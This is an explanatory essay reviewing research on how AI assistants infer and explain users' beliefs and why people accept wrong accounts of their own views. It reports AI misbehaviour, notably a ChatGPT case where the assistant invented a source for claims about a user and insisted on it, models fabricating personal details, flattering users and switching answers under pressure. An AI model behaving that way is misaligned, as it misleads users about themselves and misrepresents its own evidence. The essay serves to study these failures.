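| Insight from one chat | She wants AI to speed up her writing, but this conflicts with her strong personal voice. | Several observations |
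| Insight across chats | She wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible. | Insights from several chats |

Anyone with the transcript can check the observation. The insight in the bottom row is about what Amy wants and fears, and "too pretentious" may only have been her opinion of a paragraph. If the insight from one chat is wrong, the insight built on it will probably be wrong too. The system links each insight to its evidence, which is an improvement on a note with no source. But once it has an insight, it never goes back to the observations to see whether they could be grouped or read differently.

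The instructions also encourage the model to find motives whether or not there are any to find. They require "at least 3 insights" from each set of observations, even for a day the user spent mostly answering email, and they state that insights often grow out of contradictions and tensions. When insights from different days contradict each other, the model has to consider what "unique tensions" this might reveal, although a contradiction is normally a sign that one of the two claims is wrong. The instructions don't give the model the option of reporting that it found no motive, and they don't tell it to look for a more ordinary explanation.

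This makes it easy to end up with a generic motive that would fit almost anyone in the person's position. For example, Zhao and colleagues list as accurate the insight that a student pursues multiple commitments without a single clear focus, which probably describes most students. They also list as accurate the insight that a participant constantly prepares as a way of putting off intellectually challenging work. This is a claim about why the participant prepares so much, but a conscientious person would also prepare a lot.

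Zhao and colleagues evaluated the system by comparing its insights with statements from an earlier system, the General User Model, which mostly reports facts, such as that someone is applying for a PhD. Nine people let the software record their screens for at least four days, then gave 174 ratings of statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. For depth, defined as revealing "something important about who I am", the insights scored 1.17 and the factual statements −0.37. The factual statements scored higher for accuracy, at 1.72 compared with 1.30 for the insights.

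The paper says that the insights are deeper "without sacrificing accuracy", which is a little generous. The difference in accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance on the main test (p = 0.08) and reached it on another (p = 0.04). The choice of raters is a bigger problem. Eight of the nine were graduate students in computer science and the ninth was a research assistant. All nine used language models several times a day, and the researchers recruited them through mailing lists and word of mouth. Each person was also the only judge of the statements about them. They could reliably say whether they were applying for a PhD, but if Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right, they were much less able to say whether they prepare in order to avoid hard work. A score of 1.30 therefore shows that the raters agreed with the insights, but not that the insights were true.

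In a separate study, 12 students rated help that an AI agent proposed for their own tasks. They thought it met their underlying needs better when the agent had used insights about them (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale). So the insights seem useful, but they may still be wrong. For example, breaking a report into small steps can help a student even if the agent wrongly inferred that they were avoiding it.

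Zhao and colleagues warn that their method tends to overinterpret behaviour because it can give too much weight to minor observations. One participant called the results "dramatized". Another was told that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and wondered whether he had a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad. A third student felt that several insights described only who she was that week, since the software had recorded her activity during spring break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the system could estimate its own uncertainty or decline to interpret, but say that how to do this is an open technical problem.

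### From conclusions to a story

When the assistant answers Karin, it turns its notes and conclusions into a few sentences that all sound equally certain. The linking words add further claims. The assistant said that her family was suspicious of nuclear power, "so you picked up the view early". The "so" implies that she got the view from her family, which even a correct note about the family's suspicion would not have included.

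Much of the assistant's account may also be Karin's own theory of her thinking. The assistant can accurately note what she wrote about waste and, months later, repeat it to her as an explanation. Checking the notes against her messages would reveal no error.

The assistant can then use this story to build the next one. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) describes how a wrong answer can enter an assistant's memory and shape later answers. In the notes that Dash and colleagues studied, an average of 70 per cent of a note's words also appeared in the same conversation, including notes saved earlier in it. This rose to 84 per cent when they added notes from the user's previous conversations, which suggests that old notes also influence new ones. If the assistant saves the claim about Karin's family, it could later treat that claim as a known fact.

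### A user who asked for the evidence

One user has published an account of questioning ChatGPT's explanation of their thinking. The conversation began with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea that people let their likes and dislikes determine what they believe. ChatGPT offered to apply this idea to the user and promised to rely only on what the user had "explicitly shared". It listed real details, such as environmental law, Alaska and Switzerland, then described the user as someone who seeks complex work with a lot of autonomy and dislikes arguments made in bad faith. The user found the description uncannily good.

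The user asked for specific examples. ChatGPT replied that the user had expressed frustration with colleagues who argue brilliantly about strategy but shut down over the emotional side of the work. The user said this was false and that colleagues never came up in their chats. ChatGPT answered that it had not inferred anything and that the user had described this "many times". It also attributed another complaint to the user, about people who panic over agency decisions before they understand the law. It withdrew the claims only when the user pressed for a single example, and admitted that the user had not explicitly said these things.

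ChatGPT's memory can explain the mentions of Alaska and Switzerland, which had come up in other conversations. The user had turned on both settings that OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes, one for saved details and one for information from past chats. The rest of the answer shows two different failures. ChatGPT guessed at the user's character without a source, though the user thought the guess was correct, and it invented a source for the complaints about colleagues.

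One person's report doesn't show how often such things happen, and the user's memory of years of chats could also be wrong. A search of the chat history would show whether the complaints were there. ChatGPT's withdrawal of the claim doesn't settle the question, because a model can apologize under pressure as easily as it made the claim.

### Why the model cannot look up its own sources

Suppose Karin asks the assistant how it knows about her family. The model receives the conversation so far, including its own earlier sentence, along with any notes the software supplies, and writes a plausible continuation. It has no record of which note, message or general pattern led to that sentence. Its answer is therefore another inference, about why it wrote the sentence, much like the shoppers' explanations of why they had chosen a pair of stockings.

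If Karin's March message is in the text, the assistant can quote it, which is good evidence that she wrote it but not that it produced the explanation. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that the usual tests of citation check whether a model claims to use a document, not whether the document influenced what it wrote. A better check, similar to the counterfactual test for Karin's belief, is to remove the message and ask again. If the assistant still says that she worries about waste, it didn't need the message to produce that explanation.

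Models can lose track of which words were their own. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models a series of word pairs in which either the researchers or the model supplied the second word. When asked immediately who had supplied the word, the models always recognised their own. When asked only after the whole series, without feedback on their answers, they correctly identified 76 per cent of the researchers' words but only 38 per cent of their own. Guessing would have got 50 per cent. They were thus more likely than not to attribute their own words to the user, and their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

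"You have described that dynamic many times" is the kind of mistake the experiment would lead us to expect. However, the experiment used lists of word pairs, which are not much like a conversation about nuclear power, and it tested open models from the Gemma and Llama families, which are well behind the best assistants of late 2026.

Training may make these stories more attractive without making them more accurate. Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Sun and colleagues suggest that this strengthens the habit of meeting users' expectations even without evidence. Someone rating Karin's answer could tell whether it was coherent and whether they liked it, but not whether it was true. Distrusting companies on principle is a more flattering explanation than having been frightened by a film, and either is more satisfying than hearing that the assistant can't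 tell. None of these studies tested whether ratings have this effect on explanations of beliefs. But the ChatGPT user was delighted with the first description, so a rating at that point would have rewarded it, even though nobody had yet asked what it was based on.

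## How often assistants get users' reasons wrong

No published study appears to have measured how often assistants invent explanations of people's beliefs, and one user's argument with ChatGPT can't show it. Measuring it would require knowing what actually caused each person's belief. In Karin's case, that means knowing about a film she hasn't thought about for years. The closest studies measure something easier, such as whether a model can identify why someone sent a message a moment ago, or whether its claims about a person have any support.

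### What someone believes

Karin says in her question that she is against nuclear power, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it. When users haven't stated their views, models often misjudge them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. Two models then described each student's political views from those conversations. 71 per cent of the students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate, and 45 per cent said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's. Much stronger models have since appeared, and some of the students may have written little that was relevant to politics.

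A person's other opinions can help a model predict what they believe. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), models predicted which side someone would take with moderate accuracy overall, and were most accurate on religion, politics and science, where people's opinions tend to go together. A model that knows Karin distrusts large companies could use this pattern to predict her view of nuclear power, but even a correct prediction wouldn't show that distrust led her to that view.

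### Why someone sent a message

The most direct evidence about reasons comes from ordinary conversations with chatbots. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to get a chatbot's help with everyday tasks of their own choosing. During the conversations, they privately noted why they had sent a message and what they thought of the answers. The researchers then showed the conversations, without the notes, to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked them to guess in one sentence why the user had sent a message or how the user had reacted to an answer.

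A model from a different company compared each guess with the user's note and scored it from 1 to 5. A guess scored 1 if it contradicted the note or had nothing meaningful in common with it, 2 if the connection was vague, 3 if it captured part of the note but not the core, 4 if it captured most of it, and 5 if it meant the same thing. The average score was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. The three models' averages for reasons were between 2.83 and 3.02.

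These averages can't be turned into an error rate. An average of 2.93 could mean that nearly every guess was partly right, or that about half were excellent and half were useless.

Jin and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score how much of each reason the user had already expressed in the message, and the average was 3.22. The two scales differ slightly, so the gap between 2.93 and 3.22 may mean nothing. But the comparison is no evidence that the models worked out much about people's reasons beyond what people had written.

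In one failure, a learner asked how to start a motorcycle and what its switches do, then asked, "Is it a must for a riders licence". GPT-5.4 guessed that the learner wanted to know whether they had to know the switches to get a licence. According to the note, the learner was worried about being arrested and about having an accident while learning alone. The guess scored 1, but the conversation gave GPT-5.4 fairly good grounds for it, so it was an honest mistake rather than a confabulation.

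The scoring could also be too harsh. A student who wanted help with managing time added that people at home kept interrupting to ask for favours. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that the student wanted advice about the interruptions. The student explained in the note that a solution had seemed close, and that they had then remembered another big problem and mentioned it so that the plan would fit better. This guess scored 1 too, but the student presumably wanted the advice as well. People often have several reasons for sending a message and may give only one in a note. Some notes, such as "trying to conclude", were also too brief for any guess to match well.

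Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the notes record only thoughts people were conscious of and could put into words. They also warn that people who know they will have to give a reason may form clearer intentions than usual. Even so, people probably know why they sent a message a few seconds ago about as well as they ever know why they did something.

Their notes would be a much worse standard for a belief they have held for thirty years. If researchers marked explanations of Karin's view against her own note, an assistant that repeated her argument about waste would score 5, and one that correctly identified the film would score 1.

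### Claims without evidence

Researchers can avoid relying on people's self-knowledge by checking whether the evidence supports a claim about a person, instead of whether the person agrees with it. Sun and colleagues did this with MirageBench, a test that uses 150 invented people. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, but the model being tested receives only three facts. For example, the facts might be that someone is a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over a coffee this morning. The model then completes six tasks for that person.

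Claude Opus 4.7 extracted all 143,616 claims that twelve models made about these people and labelled each one grounded, reasonable, stereotype or fabricated. If someone mentions watching anime until four in the morning, the claim that they "might be a night owl" is reasonable, but the claim that the engineer wants to meet someone with a passion for adventure is fabricated. A human labelled 400 of the claims without seeing Claude's labels, and agreed with Claude 95 per cent of the time on whether a claim was over-inference (a stereotype or a fabrication).

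On average, 41.6 per cent of a model's claims were over-inference, but the rate depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
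| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday present | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

The question about stress is the most like Karin's because it is about what causes something in the user's mind. About two in five claims in the answers went beyond the evidence.

An assistant wouldn't necessarily confabulate two fifths of what it tells Karin. The researchers asked, "What do you think stresses me out the most in life?", which encourages guessing, and they had instructed the models to be "specific and personalized". Karin's assistant also has a year of messages to draw on, rather than three facts. Some of the labelling was also very strict. If a user asked for a weekend itinerary and the model assumed that the user was planning a weekend trip, this counted as a fabrication.

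The figure also isn't a measure of how many claims were false, since some of the unsupported ones would be true by luck.

Models over-inferred more about people who fitted a stereotype (44.8 per cent) than about people who defied one (37.0 per cent), such as a kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights. An assistant may therefore invent more about a user who seems typical of a group.

More evidence may not solve the problem. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations between ten people and an AI companion, lasting 36 to 120 days. Three systems, running Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, read each person's whole history and described how that person thinks, feels and makes decisions. They recovered 86 to 89 per cent of the details in a reference description, but only 56 to 59 per cent of the details they wrote were in that description.

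Behnam and colleagues take this to mean that the systems read more into people than people had revealed. That may be right, but AI models wrote the reference description, which people then reviewed, and it may omit things that the conversations support. The three systems agreed with one another much more than with the reference. They could all be over-interpreting in the same way, or the reference could be incomplete.

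The results for stored notes look much better than either of these. Dash and colleagues found weak or no support for only 9 per cent of the ChatGPT notes they examined. But a note mostly records what a user wrote, whereas an explanation has to go beyond that. Users' own ratings are also more favourable. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, 18 people rated 77 per cent of 215 inferences about themselves as accurate.

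### Whether models notice their own guesses

After each task, Sun and colleagues had the model label the claims in its own answer. The last column shows how much over-inference each model identified in its own answers.

| Model | Over-inference, all tasks | Over-inference, stress question | Model's own estimate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.1% | 34.3% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 34.4% | 41.6% |
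| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.6% | 35.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 37.4% | 46.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.2% | 38.5% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 39.4% | 41.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 40.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 44.5% | 41.7% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.6% | 41.8% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 42.2% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.4% | 42.5% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 45.3% | 13.0% |

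Qwen3-8B gave the lowest estimate of over-inference in its own answers, although its actual rate was the highest. Sun and colleagues report that, across the twelve models, those with lower self-estimates tended to have higher actual rates. The correlation was −0.60, but the margin of error includes zero, and without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini the correlation shrinks to about −0.33. It's safer to conclude only that a model's low estimate of its own over-inference is no reason to trust it more than another model.

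A model's labels are more useful for comparing its own answers. Given two answers from the same model, one with more over-inference than usual and one with less, the model's own labels would identify the worse answer 58 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Nine of the twelve models scored above 70 per cent.

When the same models only had to list their inferences, the judge rejected 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of those inferences. So the models can often tell a guess from a supported claim, but they don't reliably do so when answering a user.

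Guesses can also build up in an assistant's memory. In the small eight-round trial, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. It removed only 0.4 per cent of its entries from one round to the next. It had been told to keep earlier entries, but that can't fully explain the buildup, because GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-8B were told the same and still dropped at least 70 per cent of theirs each round. Sun and colleagues didn't check how many of the inferred attributes lacked support, so the trial can't show how much of an assistant's memory would be confabulation after a year.

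### Confidence, and explanations after the error

An assistant's confidence would be useful if its confident claims were usually right. Calibration is how closely the assistant's confidence in its claims matches how often they are right.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested this with three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. Six models had to match the answers to a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The boy had written formally and cautiously that he was content with life but unsure whether he was happy. The man had written about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. Guessing would get a third of the matches right.

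| Model | Matches correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

DeepSeek V4, the most confident model, attributed the boy's answer to one of the adults in 90 per cent of trials. Confidence also poorly predicted which of a model's answers were right. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was correct, and the correlation was just 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong.

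OpenAI's models improved between 2024 and 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost equalled its accuracy, and in 15 sessions it declined to match the answers. But its confidence in a particular match still did not indicate whether that match was correct.

The models did much worse without a list of ages to choose from. With the list, Claude Fable 5 matched the boy's answer correctly in 33 of 36 sessions. Without it, the model came within three years of his age, or gave a range that included 17, only 26 per cent of the time. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 never did. An assistant answering Karin's question has no list of possible causes to choose from either.

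After 603 of the sessions, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the model what had led to its answers. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, with 68 of 114 mentioning stereotyping. In one, it wrote that it had treated enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of youth. Because DeepSeek V4 was also the least accurate model, Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its answer.

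DeepSeek V4 also had far more mistakes to explain than Claude Fable 5, which could account for some of its self-criticism. But GPT-4o made about as many mistakes as DeepSeek and mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of its 114 explanations. This kind of self-criticism therefore seems to depend more on a model's style than on what it got wrong. Lee didn't test whether the cues the models named had affected their answers.

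When a user challenges an assistant's account of their beliefs, the assistant may give a similarly thoughtful explanation of its error. That explanation wouldn't show that the assistant had identified what went wrong, or that its next account would be better.

The error rates are a poor guide to other texts, because Lee used only three, which defy expectations by design. Lee also didn't test any people on the same task, and human readers might well have taken the boy for an adult too.

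### How far the results carry over to beliefs

None of these studies had the actual cause of a belief to check against.

| Study | What the models inferred | What counted as truth | Result | How far it carries over to beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Political views, from two weeks of conversations | The person's own rating | At least somewhat accurate for 45% or 71% of people, depending on the model | It concerns what people believe, not why |
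| Jin and colleagues | Why someone sent a message | The person's private note | 2.93 out of 5 on average | Beliefs are probably harder, because they mostly form outside the conversation and people know less about their causes |
| Sun and colleagues | Personal details, from three facts | Whether the facts supported the claim | 41.6% over-inference, and 39.8% on the question about stress | The tendency to fill gaps probably carries over, but the percentages don't |
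| Behnam and colleagues | How people think, feel and decide, from months of conversations | A description written by AI and reviewed by people | 56–59% of details matched | It suggests that a long history doesn't prevent over-interpretation, but not how often a stated cause would be wrong |
| Lee | Which of three people wrote a text | The writers' recorded ages | 23–94% correct, with confidence a poor guide | The warning about confidence and later explanations probably applies, but the error rates don't |

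## Why people accept false accounts of their own views

People often accept a wrong account of a choice they made moments earlier, which should be much easier to check than an account of a belief they have held for thirty years. So although Karin knows far more about her own life than the assistant does, she may not catch its wrong guesses about her views, and the ones she misses could do harm. Researchers often rely on this kind of knowledge when they ask people to rate what a model has inferred about them, so those ratings may miss errors too.

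### Faces and moral opinions

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

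People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Including those they later said they had noticed, the total was at most 26 per cent. They did no better when the two women looked less alike. When they explained why they had picked a face they had rejected, independent raters found the explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

Swapping the photographs can sometimes show who is wrong about their own reasons, which the stocking survey could not do. Someone who chose a blonde woman and, after the swap, says it was for her dark hair can't be describing what led to the choice. Most explanations, such as "she has a nice face," were less revealing because they would fit either photograph. A few clearly described the original choice, as when someone praised a woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn face.

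Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would notice if an experimenter swapped the faces in a study like this one.

Strangers' faces don't matter much to most people, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran the same test on moral opinions. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements underneath, next to the original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding surveillance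 appeared to have strongly favored permitting it. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, including two of the reversed ones.

People corrected 44 per cent of the reversed statements about principles and 50 per cent of those about current issues. Almost nobody suspected a trick. They assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

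The best-known result, that 69 per cent of people accepted at least one of the two reversals, is less dramatic than it sounds, because 75 per cent would accept at least one if everyone had an even chance of catching each. More strikingly, 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to three raters who didn't know what that view had been.

For example, two participants had agreed that an action can be morally permissible even if it might harm the innocent. After the reversal, one explained that "no one should have to get hurt", and the other that "innocents should never be hurt". *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* points out that both gave reasons for the view and neither mentioned a cause, such as their parents' repeated teaching.

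These people probably had real opinions and also knew the arguments on the other side. Someone who worries about both privacy and terrorism can sincerely cite either worry when asked "why do you think that?" Their original answers weren't neutral, since the undetected reversals moved them by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Hall and colleagues also note that if these people had no real opinions, then half of Sweden had no views on the most prominent moral issues of the day.

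### Choosing between AI answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested choice blindness in the kind of work companies use to train assistants. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. On some trials, they saw the answer they had picked on the next page and were asked to justify their choice. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

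People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One person, judging answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, picked one that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which contained the false claim that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

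Wu had language models sort the 200 justifications by which answer they described, and then checked the results by hand.

| What the person wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vague praise that would fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |
| A reason that fitted the answer they had really picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |

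People clearly defended the answer they had rejected in only about a fifth of cases. They were more likely to give a reason that fitted their real choice. One person, for example, praised the detail about what Columbus had wanted to do, which was in the answer they had picked but not in the one on the screen. Wu takes this as a sign of implicit memory. These people may instead have failed to read the new page properly and written down the reason they already had in mind. Either way, they didn't correct the false record, but what they wrote may have been an accurate account of their choice.

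The 91 per cent figure is a poor guide to how Karin would react to a false statement about nuclear power. The annotators were paid to compare unfamiliar texts, and their choices matched those already recorded for the same pairs only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In many cases they probably had only a slight preference.

### People who notice and say nothing

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) that people often notice the swap but don't report it. Experimenters don't ask participants to report mismatches, because that would reveal the trick. Participants who see the wrong picture may think they pressed the wrong key, not care enough to mention it, or feel awkward about accusing the experimenter.

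To test this, Grassi and colleagues had 64 people choose between pictures on a computer, with photographs in one experiment and women's faces in another. They swapped the pictures in eight of the 30 trials and left each swapped picture on the screen for five seconds before asking for an explanation. They also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened more after swaps, whether or not the person mentioned the swap. People also failed to report swaps they had noticed.

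Grassi and colleagues overstate this evidence by calling it conclusive. A wider pupil suggests that something about the picture was unexpected, but the person may not have known what. In the first experiment, only 11 people provided pupil data for swaps that they hadn't reported. People may also exaggerate afterwards how much they noticed, because they don't like to admit having argued against their own opinion. Hall and colleagues suspected this of their own participants. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* reports "unconscious detection", which would fall between seeing the swap and missing it.

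Wu found some support for the objection. Forty per cent of the annotators showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards although they hadn't objected to any of the swaps. But even the people who described it had missed most of their own swaps.

If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the early experiments suggested. Karin may then know herself better too, but we could infer even less from her silence. If she sees that the assistant is wrong about her family and doesn't bother to correct it, the transcript will look the same as if she had believed it.

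### When the user objects and the assistant gives way

If Karin does object, the assistant's reply isn't much of a check either. Wu also had fifteen language models choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. The experimenter then calmly attributed the opposite choice to each model, for instance by writing "Great, so you preferred Response A" to one that had picked B.

Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the false statement, accepting it at most 1.5 per cent of the time. The other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. The models could look back at the correct choice, which was still in their text, whereas the human annotators had to rely on memory. Some models also seem to have depended on their own written reasons. When Wu had the models first give only a letter, without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement more often. DeepSeek-R1's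 rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

In another version, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but added, "I think you should reconsider", and said that the other answer was much better. Across the thirteen models for which Wu had clean data, the median rate of switching was 91.4 per cent. The experimenter had offered no argument, and a model that switches nine times out of ten isn't weighing the merits. Switching isn't always a mistake, though, since some of the pairs must have been close and a second opinion is a reason to look again. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

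Suppose Karin says, "No, it's really about the cost." A model like these would probably agree and explain how cost fits everything she has said. She might take this as confirmation, but the model would have agreed just as readily if she had said it was about safety.

### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

A swap replaces a definite choice with its opposite. Assistants usually make softer claims, which people can accept without making any mistake about themselves.

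The classic demonstration is Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Forer gave his introductory psychology class a personality test and a week later handed each student a description of their personality. All the students got the same text, most of it from an astrology book sold at newsstands. On average, they rated its accuracy 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Dickson and Kelly's *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (1985) reports that only five students rated it below 4. Colby College puts the class size at 39. According to the University of Western Ontario's *The Barnum Effect*, repetitions in the 1970s and 1980s averaged 4.2.

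Students read a description that said they were sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved, and that "some of your aspirations tend to be rather unrealistic". People tend to rate such descriptions as good descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the personal validation effect, or the Barnum or Forer effect.

The students weren't exactly wrong, because most people are sociable on some days and reserved on others, but they mistook this for evidence that the test had revealed something about them. Forer compares such traits to having two eyes, which is true of every vertebrate and so doesn't distinguish one from another.

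The assistant's remark that Karin doesn't trust companies to look after anything for ten thousand years has the same weakness. She would agree with it, but most people would say the same of themselves, including many who support nuclear power. The remark can be true of her without explaining why she holds her own view.

The same goes for the description that the ChatGPT user found uncannily good. Few professionals would say they prefer simple work under close supervision or enjoy bad faith.

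### Flattery

That description was also flattering. Eunhae Lee's *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) tested how much flattery matters. 238 people filled in questionnaires about their star sign and personality, then played ten rounds of an investment game with imaginary money. Each person received three predictions of their future investing, one supposedly based on astrology, one on a personality profile and one on an AI model's analysis of their play.

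Lee had written the predictions in advance. Half the people read that they would invest rationally and earn above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Everyone rated the predictions on scales from 1 to 7. The estimates below are for the predictions that supposedly came from the AI.

| How people rated the prediction | Unflattering | Flattering | Increase |
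|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.83 | 5.20 | 36% |
| Personal to them | 3.88 | 5.50 | 42% |
| Reliable | 3.39 | 4.30 | 27% |
| Useful | 3.72 | 4.53 | 22% |

The biggest increase was in how personal the prediction seemed, although nobody had received a personal one. The study doesn't quite show that people believe whatever flatters them, because Lee didn't compare the predictions with how participants had played. If most participants had invested cautiously, they had a good reason to find "rational" more accurate than "impulsive".

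The experiment also provides some evidence of deference, or accepting a claim because of its source. The three predictions were almost identical apart from an opening flourish about the Moon or the user's "digital whispers", but people rated the astrological one 0.66 points less valid than the AI one. They rated the personality prediction about the same as the AI's, so they may have distrusted astrology rather than trusted AI in particular.

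### Fortune-telling with chatbots

Many people in China now ask chatbots to tell their fortunes. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, analysed 1,045 social media posts about this and interviewed 20 users, who also tried it during the interview. Seventeen of the 20 noticed the chatbot adapting its answers to their tone and expectations. It complimented them, or mentioned a setback and then said things would soon improve. They largely accepted this, and two said they expected it or were happy with it because it gave them confidence and hope. Two others would have preferred a neutral tone, which they thought would make the answers more credible.

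About 36 per cent of the posts expressed scepticism, such as "Why do I feel like it's saying nice things on purpose?", while 28 per cent expressed trust. Many of these users evidently knew that the answers were meant to please them and enjoyed them anyway. If such a user says "that's so me", they may mean only that they liked the answer.

Users also read their own meaning into what chatbots told them. When a chatbot told one person to pay attention to their kidneys, the person took this as advice to go to bed earlier. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in more than 23,000 posts and comments and 32 interviews with users and professional fortune-tellers. People who called a reading accurate often said that it fitted their life story or that later events had confirmed it, though many different events can seem to confirm a vague prediction.

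Some users tried to check the answers by asking again or by comparing several models. This can expose a random guess, but models that have learned the same stereotypes will make the same mistake. This may have happened with the three systems that Behnam and colleagues tested.

Most of these readings were about romance, careers and luck, and many people asked for fun. Karin asked a serious question and may judge the answer more strictly. But she has less reason to be wary, since she doesn't think of the assistant as a fortune-teller.

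### Approving an AI's version of one's own opinion

In the study closest to Karin's situation, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political proposals each. For each proposal, people rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph on their behalf, based on the rating, the bullet points or the person's own paragraph. The researchers asked people to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

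People edited the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, and most edits were small. In 63 per cent of cases, they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own for communicating their opinion. About half of the time, they said this was because it reflected their opinion better.

When the AI had received only a number, it had to come up with every reason in the paragraph. People still preferred its version more than half of the time, and edited it less than 30 per cent of the time. They had written down their own reasons minutes earlier and could easily have compared the two. The AI may often have given the same reasons, since most political questions have a few standard arguments. People can also prefer a paragraph for communicating an opinion without claiming that they hold the opinion for those reasons. But the result suggests that people readily endorse arguments that a model has come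 up with for them.

The researchers then had about 10,000 other people read both versions without knowing which was which. On scales from 0 to 100, these readers rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI's version, and rated the writing 23.4 points more informative. The writers had said they would welcome clearer and more informative text but mostly didn't want to seem more extreme.

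Röttger and colleagues call these differences distortions, but they measured how far the AI's version departed from the impression the writer's own paragraph gave. A clumsy paragraph can understate what its author thinks, so some writers may have been right that the AI's version was closer to their opinion.

Writers might have been unaware of the problem, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 669 new writers and warned some of them, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Those writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a version. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred the AI's version.

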